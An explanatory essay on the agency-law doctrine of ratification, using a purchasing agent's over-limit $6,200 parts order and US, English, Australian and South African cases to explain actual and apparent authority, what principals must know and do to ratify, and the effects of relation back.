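# Ratification of an agent's unauthorized acts, and how repeated acquiescence widens authority

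## Authority and the two questions an unauthorized act raises

In the law of agency, ratification is a principal's later assent to an act that an agent had no authority to do, and it gives the act the effect of an authorized one. The principal is the person or organization that the agent acts for and that has the right to control the agent. The third party is the person outside that relationship with whom the agent deals, such as a supplier or a bank. Any organization that works through other people will eventually find that one of them has overspent a budget or made a promise without authority. Sometimes the principal then expressly approves or refuses the act. Often it acquiesces, meaning that it learns of the act and does not object.

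An unauthorized act raises two questions: whether it binds the principal, and whether the agent may act the same way again. The questions are easy to confuse because the same conduct tends to bear on both, and a principal that considers only the act at hand can end up changing what its agent may do later. Companies that use AI agents (software that carries out tasks with some independence) also have to answer both questions, even though *Agency, Partnerships, and LLCs* (Kleinberger, 2011) excludes machines and computer programs from the law's class of agents.

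Suppose a small manufacturer lets its buyer spend up to $5,000 per parts order. She places an order for $6,200, and the supplier accepts it. No one has shipped, paid or complained yet. Whether the manufacturer must complete the purchase depends on what authority the buyer had. To answer that, American lawyers usually start with the Restatement (Third) of Agency, published in 2006.

### What a Restatement is

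A Restatement summarizes judge-made law in numbered rules that resemble a statute but are not legislation. The American Law Institute (2025), the private organization that produces Restatements, writes them mainly for courts and tries to state clearly the law as it stands, or as a court might properly state it. Each section opens with a rule in bold type, called the "black letter", followed by comments and worked illustrations. According to the American Law Institute's *What is inside a Restatement?* (2025), its members and Council approve the rule, comments and illustrations, while the notes on sources at the end of a section are the drafters' work alone.

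The Restatements do not have the force of law, but courts rely on them heavily. In *Relying on Restatements*, Balganesh (2022) found nearly 10,000 court decisions that cite a Restatement, and he criticizes judges for too often reading the text as if it were a statute. He also cites Justice Antonin Scalia's 2015 warning that modern Restatements are "of questionable value, and must be used with caution." According to The ALI Adviser, the drafters may depart from the majority rule and propose one they consider better, as long as they disclose the departure and explain it. A court may therefore adopt, adapt or disregard a section, and some courts require more for apparent authority than the Restatement does.

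### Actual authority: what the agent believes

Under section 1.01 of the American Law Institute's *Restatement of Agency (Third) Excerpts* (2006), an agency relationship arises when a principal "manifests assent" to having someone else act for it and under its control, and that person agrees to do so. A manifestation is words or conduct from which others infer what a person wants, so a private wish doesn't count. Section 1.03 covers conduct as well as speech and writing, and even silence can be a manifestation where one would expect an objection. Kleinberger gives the example of Henry II, who exclaimed in front of his barons that he wanted to be rid of Thomas Becket. The barons took him at his word and killed the archbishop. In Kleinberger's analysis, they acted as the king's agents even if he never meant it, because they interpreted his outburst reasonably.

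Under section 2.01, an agent has actual authority if, when she acts, she reasonably believes, in accordance with the principal's manifestations to her, that the principal wishes her to act that way. She must actually hold the belief, and it must be reasonable. In one of the Restatement's illustrations, a photographer's business manager is authorized to endorse and deposit checks, and he understands that his authority stops there. He endorses a magazine's check that has a legend printed on the back releasing all the photographer's claims against the magazine. He has no actual authority to release those claims. Kleinberger adds that this would be so even if a reasonable manager could have believed he had that authority, because this manager did not believe it.

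The belief can also fail because it is unreasonable. In Open Casebook's *Agency Law* (2025), a shop owner hands an assistant five dollars and asks for a cup of coffee, and the assistant buys a $12,000 espresso machine on the owner's account. The assistant may sincerely think that the owner will be pleased, but a request for a five-dollar coffee gives him no reasonable ground to think so.

Actual authority can be express or implied. Express authority covers what the principal told the agent to do. Implied authority, under section 2.02, also lets the agent do what is "necessary or incidental to achieving the principal's objectives", as the agent reasonably understands them. For example, a driver with a package to take across the country may buy gasoline on the principal's account. A 2009 Nebraska Supreme Court case, reprinted by Open Casebook, shows the limits of implied authority. A son had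 for years signed medical papers for his elderly mother, on her instructions. When she entered a nursing home, he signed the admission forms, including an agreement to arbitrate any dispute. The court held that he had authority to sign the papers that the home required for admission but not the arbitration agreement, which was optional.

An express limit overrides any authority an agent might otherwise infer from custom or convenience. The manufacturer's buyer knew her limit, so she could not reasonably believe that the manufacturer wished her to exceed it with a $6,200 order, even if the order was a sensible way to keep the production line supplied. Under section 2.02, an agent must also interpret her instructions in light of her duty of loyalty and any meaning she knows the principal gives them, so she may not exploit loopholes. A buyer who split a $6,200 purchase into two orders of $3,100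 to stay under the limit would have trouble claiming actual authority for either.

### Apparent authority: what the third party believes

The supplier may know nothing of this, and apparent authority protects third parties in that position. Section 2.03 defines it as a power to affect the principal's legal relations with a third party. It exists when the third party reasonably believes that the agent has authority and the belief is traceable to the principal's manifestations. Open Casebook's *Apparent Authority* (2025) explains that actual and apparent authority both require a reasonable belief traceable to the principal, but actual authority depends on the agent's belief and apparent authority on the third party's.

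The belief must trace back to the principal, so an impostor cannot bind a stranger. Kleinberger imagines a well-dressed salesman with glossy brochures who sells burial insurance door to door for a company that has never heard of him. The customer's belief may be reasonable, but the company did nothing to cause it and owes nothing. An agent's own account of her authority counts only when she has some authority and describes it accurately. In an example similar to the $5,000 limit, Kleinberger describes a horse buyer who tells a rancher that she may pay up to $2,500 a horse, which is true that day. Her company later cuts the figure to $1,700 without telling the rancher, and she then agrees to buy a horse for $2,200. The rancher should be able to hold the company to the price, because the company had authorized her earlier, truthful statement.

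A principal can also make a manifestation to a third party without contacting it directly. Giving someone a job is enough if people in that job customarily have certain powers and nobody has told the third party otherwise. For example, a company that employs a "purchasing agent" gives her apparent authority to make ordinary and usual purchases.

Neither the second nor the third Restatement requires the third party to show that it relied on the appearance of authority to its detriment, but many courts do. The Ninth Circuit's *Apparent Agency*, a model jury instruction for the federal courts of the western United States, requires a claimant to prove detrimental reliance. Kleinberger doubts that the difference matters much in practice, since a third party who has lost nothing seldom has a claim worth pursuing. It could matter in the buyer's case on the day of the order, before the supplier has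 cut any metal.

### Who must answer for the $6,200 order

Suppose the supplier knows the buyer as the manufacturer's purchasing agent and has never heard of the $5,000 limit. Purchasing agents place orders like this one, for $6,200 of parts, every week. The supplier reasonably believes that the buyer has authority, and that belief is traceable to the manufacturer, which gave her the job. Under the Restatement's rule, the manufacturer must take the parts and pay for them, and the supplier must deliver them, even if the manufacturer never approves the order.

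The buyer is still in the wrong. Kleinberger calls "apparent authority" a misnomer, because it gives the agent the power to bind the principal but no right to use it. Under section 8.09 an agent has a duty to act only within her actual authority, so if the order costs the manufacturer money, it can seek to recover the loss from her. But it cannot use its private instructions against the supplier. The Indiana Court of Appeals (1923) restated this old rule in a dispute over plants bought by an agent whose limit, his principal claimed, was $100. It held that a principal is liable for an act within the general scope of the agent's authority even if the act was directly contrary to instructions. The rule is the same in English law. Whatley (2024), in *Authority is the eye of the beholder*, quotes a judicial passage about a managing director whose board forbids him to order goods worth more than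 £500 without its approval. The company must still honor larger orders he places with anyone who does not know of the restriction.

The outcome changes if, before the order, the manufacturer wrote to its suppliers that its buyer could not go above $5,000. The supplier can then no longer reasonably believe that she has authority for $6,200, so she has neither actual nor apparent authority. If nothing further happens, the order binds neither the manufacturer nor the supplier. In this case the manufacturer's reaction matters, because its later assent can make the order binding on both.

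Real cases are often less clear, because a third party may have had hints of a limit but no letter stating it, and because a job title supports only what is usual for the job. Both problems came up in a Missouri case about a manufacturer's purchasing agent, John Bajt. His employer, GAF, let buyers at his level sign purchase orders of up to $25,000 and for up to a year. He signed a ten-year contract to buy wood chips worth more than $800,000 a year, and never sent a copy to headquarters. The supplier sued when GAF stopped taking deliveries. Dixon (1986), writing for the Missouri Court of Appeals in *Hamilton Hauling, Inc. v. GAF Corp*, found no evidence to support apparent authority. Bajt had never made a long-term contract before, nobody showed that buyers like him customarily did, and two of the supplier's associates testified that they had warned the supplier about Bajt's limits. These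 facts are very different from those of an order that runs $1,200 over a private ceiling.

### The order already placed and the next one

Courts judge an agent's authority as of the moment she acts. As Kleinberger puts it, attribution (treating the agent's act as the principal's) is specific to the transaction and sensitive to time. If a third party claims that an agent bound her principal last Friday at three o'clock, the claim depends on the power she had then. Ratification is the one exception, because it depends on both the moment of the act and the later moment when the principal affirms it.

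The same conduct can therefore bear on both questions in different ways. Suppose the supplier ships the parts and the manufacturer pays the $6,200 invoice. Because the payment came after the order, it cannot have shaped what the buyer or the supplier believed when she placed it. It can affect that order only as evidence that the manufacturer, knowing what had happened, chose to accept it. But the payment comes before the buyer's next $6,200 order, so it is part of the history from which she and the supplier form their beliefs about what the manufacturer wants, and it may help make those beliefs reasonable.

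But it may not. If the manufacturer pays and tells both of them that the $5,000 limit stands, it has accepted the old order without giving either of them reason to expect it to accept another one over the limit. If it tells only the buyer, she has no actual authority for a second $6,200 order, but the supplier, who has seen only the payment, may have a fair argument that she appears to have it. The strength of that argument depends on what else the supplier knows, and a single payment is weak evidence of a general permission.

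In an example from Kleinberger, the caretaker of an apartment complex calls in the same roofing firm several times, and each time the owner pays the invoice without comment. After the next repair, the owner refuses to pay, saying the caretaker has no authority to order repairs. Even if the owner is right about the caretaker's actual authority, the roofing firm can collect. The earlier payments settled those bills and also gave the firm reason to believe that the caretaker could order the next repair.

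The answers can also differ the other way, when the principal rejects an unauthorized act but authorizes similar acts in future. Suppose the supplier knew of the buyer's $5,000 limit, and the manufacturer refuses the $6,200 order but decides that the limit is too low for a busy factory and raises it to $10,000. The refused order still does not bind the manufacturer, because the buyer had no authority when she placed it and nobody has approved it since. If she places an identical order after the limit is raised, the manufacturer will have to pay for it.

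## Deciding whether the principal has ratified the act

If the supplier knew about the $5,000 limit, the buyer's $6,200 order binds nobody unless the manufacturer later accepts it. The manufacturer can do that without signing anything. Under section 4.01 of the Restatement, which the Colorado Court of Appeals applied in *Siener v. Zeff* (2008), a person ratifies an act by manifesting assent to its legal effects, or by conduct that justifies a reasonable assumption of assent. Paying the invoice or using the parts may be enough.

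Assent is the last requirement to consider, because the principal's conduct reveals little until one knows what the principal knew, and it is irrelevant if the agent was acting for someone else. The Judicial Council of California's *CACI No. 3710. Ratification* (2025), a model jury instruction for that state's courts, follows this order. The claimant must prove that the agent purported to act for the principal, that the principal then learned of the unauthorized conduct and all the material facts, and that the principal approved the conduct. Sections 4.03, 4.06 and 4.01 of the Restatement contain the same requirements, and section 4.04 adds that the principal must have legal capacity.

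Whoever claims that the principal ratified the act has to prove it. That will usually be the supplier, suing for the price of the parts. But if the parts had become scarce and the supplier wanted to back out, the manufacturer would have to prove its own ratification.

### Acting on the principal's behalf

Under section 4.03, a principal can ratify an act only if the person who did it acted, or claimed to act, as the principal's agent. The buyer's order meets this test because she placed it in the manufacturer's name. If she had ordered the parts for her own business, the manufacturer could not take over the bargain by approving it.

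In the Ninth Circuit's *Kristensen v. Credit Payment Services Inc* (2018), this requirement defeated the claims against four of the five defendants. Flemming Kristensen had received a text message offering him a loan of up to $5,000. The message violated the Telephone Consumer Protection Act, a federal statute that restricts automated calls and texts to cell phones. Click Media, a marketing company, had hired the sender, AC Referral, to find loan customers. Click Media supplied these customers to LeadPile, a lead-trading company, which supplied them to three payday lenders. Kristensen sued everyone except the sender and argued that they had ratified the texts by accepting the customers. But AC Referral had no contract with LeadPile or the lenders and had never heard of them before the lawsuit. It could not have been acting for them or claiming to, so the judges did not need to ask what they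 knew. They still had to consider the claim against Click Media, because it had hired AC Referral.

An agent sometimes acts for a principal without saying so. Suppose the buyer had placed the order in her own name but meant it for the manufacturer. Under the third Restatement, an undisclosed principal may ratify. DeMott, who led the drafting, explains in *Ratification* that the choice should be the principal's. The second Restatement allowed ratification only if the actor had purported to be someone's agent. English law still has that rule, and the decisions cited in the California instruction apply it too.

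Capacity is rarely a problem for a going concern like the manufacturer. It matters more when a principal is ill or under age. According to DeMott, American law requires capacity only on the day of ratification, as long as the principal existed when the agent acted. English and Scots law require the principal to have had capacity both when the agent acted and at ratification. She thinks the stricter rule can be unfair to individuals. If a third party willingly bargained with the agent of a temporarily incapacitated person, she sees no good reason to let the third party out of the deal once that person recovers and wants to go ahead.

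### What the principal must know

A principal that approves an act without knowing the material facts has not ratified it. Material facts are those that would matter to a reasonable principal deciding whether to accept the act. If the buyer's manager initials a $6,200 parts order believing it came to $4,200, the initials do not commit the manufacturer to pay the $6,200.

An exception applies when the principal knows it lacks the facts and goes ahead anyway. The Ninth Circuit in *Kristensen* borrowed two examples from the Restatement's illustrations to section 4.06. In one, an agent buys a chandelier without authority. The principal knows the chandelier came from an old building but approves the purchase without inspecting it, and so takes the risk that it needs expensive rewiring. In the other, a customer writes that it is increasing its order because of a new return policy and better product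 quality. The principal knows that neither exists but affirms the contract, and so takes the risk that its agent lied to get the sale. South Africa's Supreme Court of Appeal has quoted a similar rule from a 1907 judgment, under which the principal must either know all the material circumstances or mean to confirm the agent's action whatever those circumstances are.

Few principals admit that they decided not to investigate. Under comment d to section 4.06, a judge or jury may therefore infer that decision if the principal knew of facts that would have led a reasonable person to investigate, and ratified without doing so. Strictly, these warning signs are evidence that the principal chose to ratify without the facts. Courts often simplify this test. The Colorado Court of Appeals, in its summary of the law, treated knowledge of such warning signs as an alternative to full knowledge. The simpler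 test is harder on a principal that was merely careless, since carelessness is weak evidence of a choice to ratify without the facts.

### Two telephone cases

Click Media's contract allowed AC Referral to find customers by text message and required AC Referral to obey the telephone statute. Kristensen argued that these terms were enough of a warning sign to oblige Click Media to check whether AC Referral was obeying the statute. The Ninth Circuit disagreed and held that Click Media had not ratified the texts, because knowing that an agent is engaged in a common kind of marketing would not lead a reasonable person to suspect that it is breaking the law.

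The court answered another of Kristensen's points less convincingly. Click Media had contacted AC Referral about allegedly unlawful texts in April 2012 and March 2013. The judges disregarded both occasions because they fell outside the five weeks, in December 2011 and January 2012, that the class action covered. But ratification depends on what a principal learns after the act, and the court did not explore whether this mattered here. A company that found out in April about texts sent in December, and was still collecting money from them, might well have ratified them.

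The Ninth Circuit reached a different result fourteen months later in *Henderson v. United Student Aid Funds, Inc.* (2019). Shyriaa Henderson had stopped repaying her student loans, and five debt collection companies began calling her with prerecorded messages on a number she had never given her lender. She contended that they were combining automatic dialing with skip tracing, which means finding phone numbers that a debtor did not supply. A collector may lawfully use either technique, but it violates the statute if it autodials a traced cell phone number without consent. Henderson sued USA Funds, which owned her debt. USA Funds had hired a servicing company, Navient, and Navient had hired the collectors.

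USA Funds pointed out that it had no contract with the collectors, just as the lenders had none with AC Referral. Two of the three judges thought a jury could still find that the collectors had claimed to act for USA Funds. The collectors told borrowers they were calling about a loan that USA Funds owned, and they negotiated, deferred and accepted payments on its behalf. AC Referral's text, by contrast, did not identify its sender. The majority added that in most jurisdictions a principal can ratify the act of someone who only pretended to be its agent. In an order about six weeks later, the Ninth Circuit amended that passage to distinguish one of its earlier decisions, which had applied California law. Whether a principal can ratify such an act may therefore depend on which jurisdiction's law governs.

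The majority relied mostly on USA Funds' audits as evidence of knowledge. In 2000, 2009 and 2010 the auditors had noted improper collection practices and recommended corrective action. USA Funds also knew that borrowers had sued collectors over their calls. It kept accepting the loan payments and did not object when Navient continued to use the same companies. The majority held that a jury could find either that USA Funds knew of the practices or that it was willfully ignorant of them. It sent the case back to the trial court, and no court had yet found that USA Funds had ratified anything.

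Judge Jay Bybee dissented and examined each item of audit evidence. The 2010 finding concerned an "incorrect phone number", and the 2000 finding concerned repeated calls to a phone not associated with the borrower. Nothing in the record showed that a collector had traced either number or dialed it automatically, and both could have been wrong numbers. When USA Funds found problems, it reported them to Navient and asked for a correction. Bybee thought the majority had in effect made USA Funds strictly liable, meaning liable regardless of what it knew or approved.

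The dissenting judge is more persuasive on actual knowledge, because someone reading a note about a wrong number would not learn from it that a collector is autodialing traced numbers. The majority's case for willful ignorance is stronger. Repeated audit findings and a history of lawsuits would make many people look further, and Click Media had no comparable warnings during the relevant period. Even so, asking for a correction is not assent. The judges' main disagreement was over whether asking was enough when USA Funds kept taking the money and did little to find out whether anything had changed. The majority contrasted USA Funds with the home security manufacturers in a Fourth Circuit case, who investigated complaints about their retailers' calls and then ended their contracts with the offenders.

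### Whose knowledge counts in an organization

A company knows things only through people, and the right person has to know about the act. The buyer's own knowledge of her order cannot be enough, because then every principal would know of every unauthorized act from the start and the knowledge requirement would always be met.

The Arkansas Supreme Court's *Texarkana v. Friedell* (1907) is a severe example. A city attorney hired another lawyer, Friedell, without authority to do so, for a suit to keep a street clear. Friedell told the mayor, the next city attorney and four members of the city council that he was working on the case and expected a fee, and none of them objected. He did the work well and sent a moderate bill, but the court held that the city did not owe it because only the council, acting as a body, could ratify the hiring. The court did not attribute to the city what individual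 members had learned "by conversation on the street," or treat their acquiescence as the city's assent.

The same court had held school districts to unauthorized contracts, but it distinguished those cases from Friedell's. In one of them, the directors had kept school furniture after learning that the contract for it was illegal. Because the law empowered the directors to buy furniture, their acquiescence counted as the district's. The mayor and city attorney of Texarkana, however, had no power to hire Friedell. In the case before South Africa's Supreme Court of Appeal, the council's minutes recorded that the members had discussed the matter in full and decided to proceed with the litigation, which was clear enough evidence of an intention to ratify.

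Business corporations get less protection. In the Supreme Court of California's *Vanciel v. Kumle* (1945), a branch manager named Smethers had let a bank's debtors pay money to the wrong people, and the trial judge found that the head office never knew. The Supreme Court relied on what another branch manager, Andrew Rocca, knew, rather than treating Smethers's own knowledge as decisive. The bank had sent Rocca to look into the loan, and he learned of the payments on his visit and received a letter confirming them. Because he was acting within the scope of his authority, his knowledge was attributed to the bank, even if he told nobody.

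Whether the manufacturer knows about the order therefore depends largely on which employee reads the supplier's paperwork. If the purchasing manager reads the invoice, his knowledge counts as the manufacturer's. A warehouse hand who sees the price on a packing slip is more like one of the council members in the street, because approving purchases isn't part of his job. An accounts clerk falls somewhere between them, but if her duties include checking invoices against buyers' limits, a court could well treat her knowledge as the manufacturer's.

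### Judging assent from the outside

In the Restatement's comments, assent means an observable indication that the principal has exercised a choice, so a wholly private thought is not enough. In the United States, the principal need not announce that choice to the agent or the third party, and an internal memo approving the act could be enough. DeMott notes that German and South African law require the principal to communicate its ratification to the agent or the third party.

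In *Henderson*, the Ninth Circuit discussed an illustration of how little a principal may have to do to ratify an act. A used car salesman goes on television without permission and defames a competitor, and the dealer congratulates him on the appearance. The dealer has ratified the defamation, even though he has not mentioned it or agreed to answer for it, because a reasonable observer would take the congratulations as approval of what the salesman did.

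*4.7 Ratification* (2025), another of the Ninth Circuit's model instructions for federal juries, however, requires the principal to have made "a conscious and affirmative decision" to approve the acts while in possession of "full and complete knowledge of all relevant events". Taken literally, those words rule out ratification by a principal that merely acquiesced or chose not to find out what had happened, and "all relevant events" could cover much more than the material facts. USA Funds might well win under this wording, although the same court had held that a jury could find against it for staying silent and not investigating. The comment to the instruction cites decisions from 1963 and 1974 but neither telephone case. Model instructions are not binding law, and a lawyer whose case rests on acquiescence or willful ignorance would have good reason to ask the judge to adapt this one.

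The difference matters most when an organization never really decided anything. Suppose the purchasing manager reads the $6,200 invoice, sighs, puts it in the tray for payment and lets the production line use the parts. Her state of mind doesn't matter under the Restatement's test, because people who mean to reject an order don't act this way. Under the federal instruction, however, a juror could doubt that she made an affirmative decision to approve the order.

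California law falls between the two. Jurors may infer approval from conduct, but in *Chong v. Mardirossian Akaragian LLP*, a recent dispute over a law firm's fee, the judges repeated that the inference should rest on "unequivocal evidence".

### When keeping a benefit shows assent

Principals most often ratify by keeping what the agent got for them. *Section 197 of The Indian Contract Act, 1872*, gives two illustrations. In one, an agent buys goods for someone without authority, and that person then sells them on his own account. In the other, an agent lends out someone's money without authority, and the owner later accepts interest from the borrower. Each principal has impliedly ratified the transaction, because his conduct is hard to explain unless he accepted it. The *Chong* judges added that it would be unfair to let a principal take the benefits of an unauthorized bargain and disclaim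 its burdens.

Both reasons apply only if the principal could have declined the benefit. If it was entitled to the benefit anyway, keeping it does not show ratification. Suppose the supplier already owed the manufacturer replacements for a defective batch and sent them in the same crate as the $6,200 order. The manufacturer can keep the replacements without ratifying the order.

Keeping a benefit also does not prove assent if the principal has no practical way to give it back. Justice Isaacs explained why in the High Court of Australia's *City Bank of Sydney v. McLaughlin* (1909). He cited a case in which one person's spending had benefited another's property, and the owner could have refused the benefit only by abandoning the property. Nobody could expect him to do that, so keeping the property showed no election or assent. In another example, one party to a lawsuit paid for an appeal that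 overturned a judgment against several people. The others gained from the result but did not have to share the cost.

*Siener v. Zeff* is a harder case, because the money came from someone else and equaled the amount of the unauthorized settlement. George Siener had been hurt in a car accident. His lawyer settled the claim with the other driver's insurer for $25,000 without telling him, cashed the check and disappeared with the money. Siener then applied to a state fund that compensates victims of dishonest lawyers, and it paid him $25,000. About a year later he hired a new lawyer and tried to revive the injury claim. The trial judge dismissed it, ruling that Siener had ratified the settlement by taking the fund's money.

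The Colorado Court of Appeals reversed. The fund exists to reimburse clients for money their lawyers steal, and nothing in its rules or in the agreement Siener signed indicated that taking its money would settle his claim against the driver. He could have ratified the settlement only if he knew that taking the money would have this effect. The evidence was mixed. Siener had told the insurer that the settlement was unauthorized and had written to the fund that he never agreed to it, but in an affidavit he called the stolen money his portion of the settlement proceeds. The court sent the case back for a finding on ratification before any trial. If the trial court found that he had not ratified the settlement, Siener could pursue his claim only if he placed the $25,000 in escrow, so that he would not be paid twice.

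DeMott takes the case to show that a principal must assent to something specific, and that ambiguity about what that is weighs against ratification. The Colorado judges also required Siener to understand the legal effect of what he did, including that he was free to reject the settlement, whereas section 4.06 mentions only material facts. That requirement sensibly protects an injured man with no lawyer, but it would be odd to extend it to a manufacturer that buys parts every week and knows it can return them. The judges had no such worry in *Chong*, where a client accepted a settlement that his former lawyers had made without his consent, because he had an able new lawyer and knew that he could fight the settlement in court.

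### Suing on the transaction

A principal ratifies an unauthorized bargain by suing to enforce it or by relying on it as a defense. If the manufacturer sued the supplier for delivering the $6,200 order late, it could hardly also claim that there was no order. According to the Colorado Court of Appeals, the principal must understand that the suit adopts the agent's act, but judges will usually infer this understanding from the complaint or answer itself.

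The other side in *Siener* argued that his application to the fund was a claim of this kind, since it was based on the settlement. The court disagreed because he had filed no pleading against either his old lawyer or the insurer. He was reporting a theft to a fund that reimburses victims of theft. A manufacturer that reports its buyer's overspending to its own insurer, or in a disciplinary proceeding, could similarly argue that it is using the order as proof of what she did wrong, not asking anyone to perform it.

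### When silence is assent

Silence is the weakest evidence of assent, and courts disagree about how much it needs behind it. DeMott starts from the position that a principal who learns of an unauthorized act and says nothing has not indicated any consent, even if it knows all the facts. Something else has to make the silence meaningful. The principal may have dealt with this third party through this agent before, for instance, and have reason to know that the third party will take a failure to object as acceptance. (What silence over a series of acts does to the agent's future authority is a separate matter.)

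The Australian judges also began from the rule that a man does not generally have to repudiate what others do in his name. John McLaughlin, a solicitor, signed a power of attorney in favor of his wife in 1900 while he was insane, so the power was void. She used his bank account to repay £2,100 to a trust from which he had apparently taken that sum, and £1,775 to settle the claims of one of his clients. McLaughlin regained his sanity in about 1903. He did not try to get either sum back, but in 1907 he sued to cancel the mortgage and recover the title deeds that his wife had given the bank as security.

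Chief Justice Griffith and Justice Barton held that silence may be convincing evidence of ratification when the principal knows that others have put themselves at a disadvantage for his benefit and can escape it only if he speaks promptly. By the time McLaughlin sued, his client had lost the right to pursue the original claim. McLaughlin's disapproval, however loud, made no difference if he went on enjoying what the payments had bought. The two judges ordered an inquiry in case other facts explained his inaction. Justice Isaacs agreed that McLaughlin had adopted the two payments but not that he had ratified the mortgage, and would have returned his deeds.

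Suppose the manufacturer learns of the $6,200 order while the supplier still has the parts and could sell them to another customer. If the manufacturer says nothing until that customer has gone elsewhere, a court may well treat its silence as acceptance. The manufacturer is under much less pressure to speak if the supplier has not started work and has nothing to lose by waiting.

*Vanciel* is harsher in tone. The bank had lent $25,000 and, as security, was entitled to the royalties from a mine. With Smethers's acquiescence, the mining company's side made fourteen monthly payments totaling $2,800 to the borrowers instead of the bank. The bank knew of this for more than a year before it complained, at the very end of a trial. The Supreme Court of California called its passivity "tantamount to assent". But after Rocca's visit, Smethers had also persuaded those paying the royalties to raise them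 from $200 to $500 a month for ten months, and the bank took the money. They would obviously not have agreed if the bank had been demanding the earlier $2,800 again. The bank's acceptance of the higher payments makes the decision easier to defend than its silence alone would.

South African law would make both results less certain. DeMott reports that a court there will find ratification by conduct only if an intention to ratify is the sole reasonable interpretation of what the principal did. Smethers had written to Rocca that he would insist on getting the money back from the borrowers, so the bank may have disapproved of the payments and merely intended to collect from someone else. McLaughlin, too, may have been slow or badly advised. The gap between the two systems is smaller than it looks, though. California's leading case gives conduct inconsistent with any reasonable intention except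 approval as one example of implied ratification, while South Africa requires such conduct.

A third party that cannot prove assent may still be able to argue estoppel, which bars a person from denying an appearance he created once someone else has relied on it. DeMott cites section 4.08 of the American Law Institute's Restatement, under which a person who appears to have ratified may be unable to deny it if a third party reasonably changed position as a result. Section 2.05 can apply even if the principal gave no sign of assent, provided the principal knew that others believed a transaction was on its account and might act on that belief, and took no reasonable steps to correct them.

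Ratification and estoppel often produce the same result. The Estates Gazette reported an English appeal about a farm tenant whose land agent had agreed, without authority, to transfer the tenancy. The tenant never really wanted to transfer it but failed for some time to say so, and the man expecting to take over sold his own farm. The court held the tenant to the contract on the basis of ratification or estoppel, without needing to choose between them. The choice matters when nobody has yet relied on anything, because then only ratification is available.

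### The $6,200 order in three versions

Suppose again that the supplier knew of the limit and shipped the parts anyway. The crates are in the warehouse, but the purchasing manager has heard nothing about the order and the invoice is unopened on her desk. The manufacturer has not ratified the order, because nobody whose knowledge counts knows the material facts. An envelope from a regular supplier is no more of a warning sign than AC Referral's use of text messages was. But if the buyer has mentioned that she "went a bit over" and the manager releases the parts without opening the envelope, a jury could find that the manager chose not to know. An Australian court might count the unopened envelope itself against the manufacturer, since Griffith and Barton thought that "full means of knowledge are equivalent to actual knowledge", at least for someone who does nothing while a claim against him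 lapses.

In the second version, the manager reads the invoice and the production line then uses the parts. This is ratification under any of the tests except, perhaps, the literal wording of the federal jury instruction. The manufacturer knew the price, could have sent the parts back, and had no other right to them. This is ratification even if the manager complained to a colleague that she would never have approved the order. She also cannot accept the order up to $5,000 and refuse the rest, because a principal cannot ratify only part of a transaction.

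In the third version, the production line uses up the parts before the invoice arrives, and everyone assumes they came from an ordinary order within the limit. When the manager finally reads the invoice, there is nothing left to return. The manufacturer benefited from the parts, but it didn't know the facts and choose to keep them anyway, so using them doesn't show that it agreed to pay $6,200. The supplier might still claim what the parts were worth, although it would have to explain why it shipped an order it knew the buyer had no authority to place.

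The manufacturer can still ratify the order by what it does next. If it pays the full invoice without reservation, it has probably done so. Silence would be weaker evidence of ratification here than in the case of the supplier with another customer waiting, because a prompt objection could no longer get the supplier its parts back. If the line has used only half of the parts when the manager reads the invoice, every further part she lets it take is evidence that the manufacturer has accepted the whole order.

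## What ratification changes, and for whom

If the manufacturer ratifies the $6,200 order, the order counts as authorized from the day the buyer placed it. Lawyers call this "relation back". So if the supplier promised delivery within thirty days of the order, the thirty days run from the day the buyer placed it, not the day the manufacturer approved it.

Relation back is a fiction, since the buyer had no authority when she placed the order and later approval cannot change that. *The Rule in Bolton v. Lambert* (Tamaki, 1941) quotes the English judge Lord Lindley, who warned in 1901 that courts must take care "not to treat this fiction as fact". Judges have mostly followed his advice. They apply the fiction fairly strictly to the principal and the third party, but they make exceptions when a principal sues its agent, and they seldom let it harm anyone else.

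### The manufacturer and the supplier

Ratification binds both sides to the original bargain. The manufacturer must pay the $6,200 and the supplier must deliver, even if one of them has since found a better deal. The manufacturer also cannot revoke its ratification. The Georgia Code's *Ratification Relates Back to Agent's Act* (2020), for instance, makes ratification irrevocable as well as retroactive.

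Under section 4.07, a principal cannot ratify only part of a transaction, so it also answers for what the agent said to get the deal. Suppose the buyer won a discount by falsely telling the supplier that the manufacturer was about to triple its orders. If the manufacturer ratifies, it takes on the legal consequences of her lie along with the discount. DeMott explains that if principals could choose only the terms they liked, third parties would end up with contracts they never agreed to. Dutch law is more flexible. It may require the third party to accept a partial ratification to limit its own losses, and to claim the rest from the agent, who may have no money.

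Relation back has a limit even between these two. Tamaki cites an English case of 1873 in which two of the three judges thought that a principal cannot sue for a breach of contract that happened before it ratified. On that view, the manufacturer could insist on getting its parts but could not claim damages for any breach the supplier committed before the manufacturer approved the order.

### The manufacturer and the buyer

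The buyer breached her duty to the manufacturer when she exceeded her limit. Ratification normally releases her from liability for that breach, and DeMott adds that it restores any claim she has to commission or other pay. The reasoning is that a principal that knowingly accepted a deal it could have refused is responsible for its own loss. The release can cost the principal a lot of money. In one California Supreme Court case, a woman named Joyce had paid $38,750 to a creditor after a loan that involved forgeries, and a jury awarded her $30,000 against a man named Rodrigues. The court held that he owed her no damages because she had ratified the forgeries.

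This rule would be unfair to a principal that had no real choice, as Henshaw (1907) explained in *Pac. Vinegar & Pickle Works v. Smith*. Sidney Smith, president of a vinegar company, had its directors' permission to give a customer, a packing company, up to $15,000 of credit. When the customer could no longer pay its promissory notes, Smith gave it the vinegar company's checks to pay them with and took new notes in return. He charged the customer a one percent commission for this and told his directors that it was paying promptly. The customer then failed, and the directors discovered that about $60,000 of its notes were outstanding.

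The vinegar company claimed on the notes in the customer's bankruptcy, recovered part of the money, and sued Smith's estate for the balance. The estate argued that by claiming on the notes the company had ratified what Smith did. Henshaw agreed that it had ratified the sales with respect to the customer. But Smith had appeared to have authority, so the sales were valid and the company could not have rescinded them. Ratification releases an agent from liability only if the principal could still rescind once it knew all the facts. Henshaw gave the example of an agent told to sell wheat for at least a dollar a bushel who sells it for fifty cents. If the buyer reasonably relied on the agent's apparent authority, the owner has to accept the fifty cents but can recover the other fifty from the agent. Henshaw added that the vinegar company had a duty to collect what it could on the notes, because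 the amount it collected determined how much Smith owed.

Smith's estate also argued that the directors could have learned the truth from the company's books. Courts presume that directors know what is in the books, but Henshaw limited that presumption to protecting outsiders and shareholders. Otherwise a dishonest officer could record his own thefts and then plead that the board knew about them.

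The Restatement extends the exception slightly. In an illustration to section 4.02, which DeMott traces to the vinegar case, an agent lends the principal's money with neither actual nor apparent authority. The borrower becomes insolvent, and the principal files a claim in the bankruptcy. This principal, unlike the vinegar company, is free to disown the loan. But disowning it would not bring the money back, so filing the claim does not release the agent.

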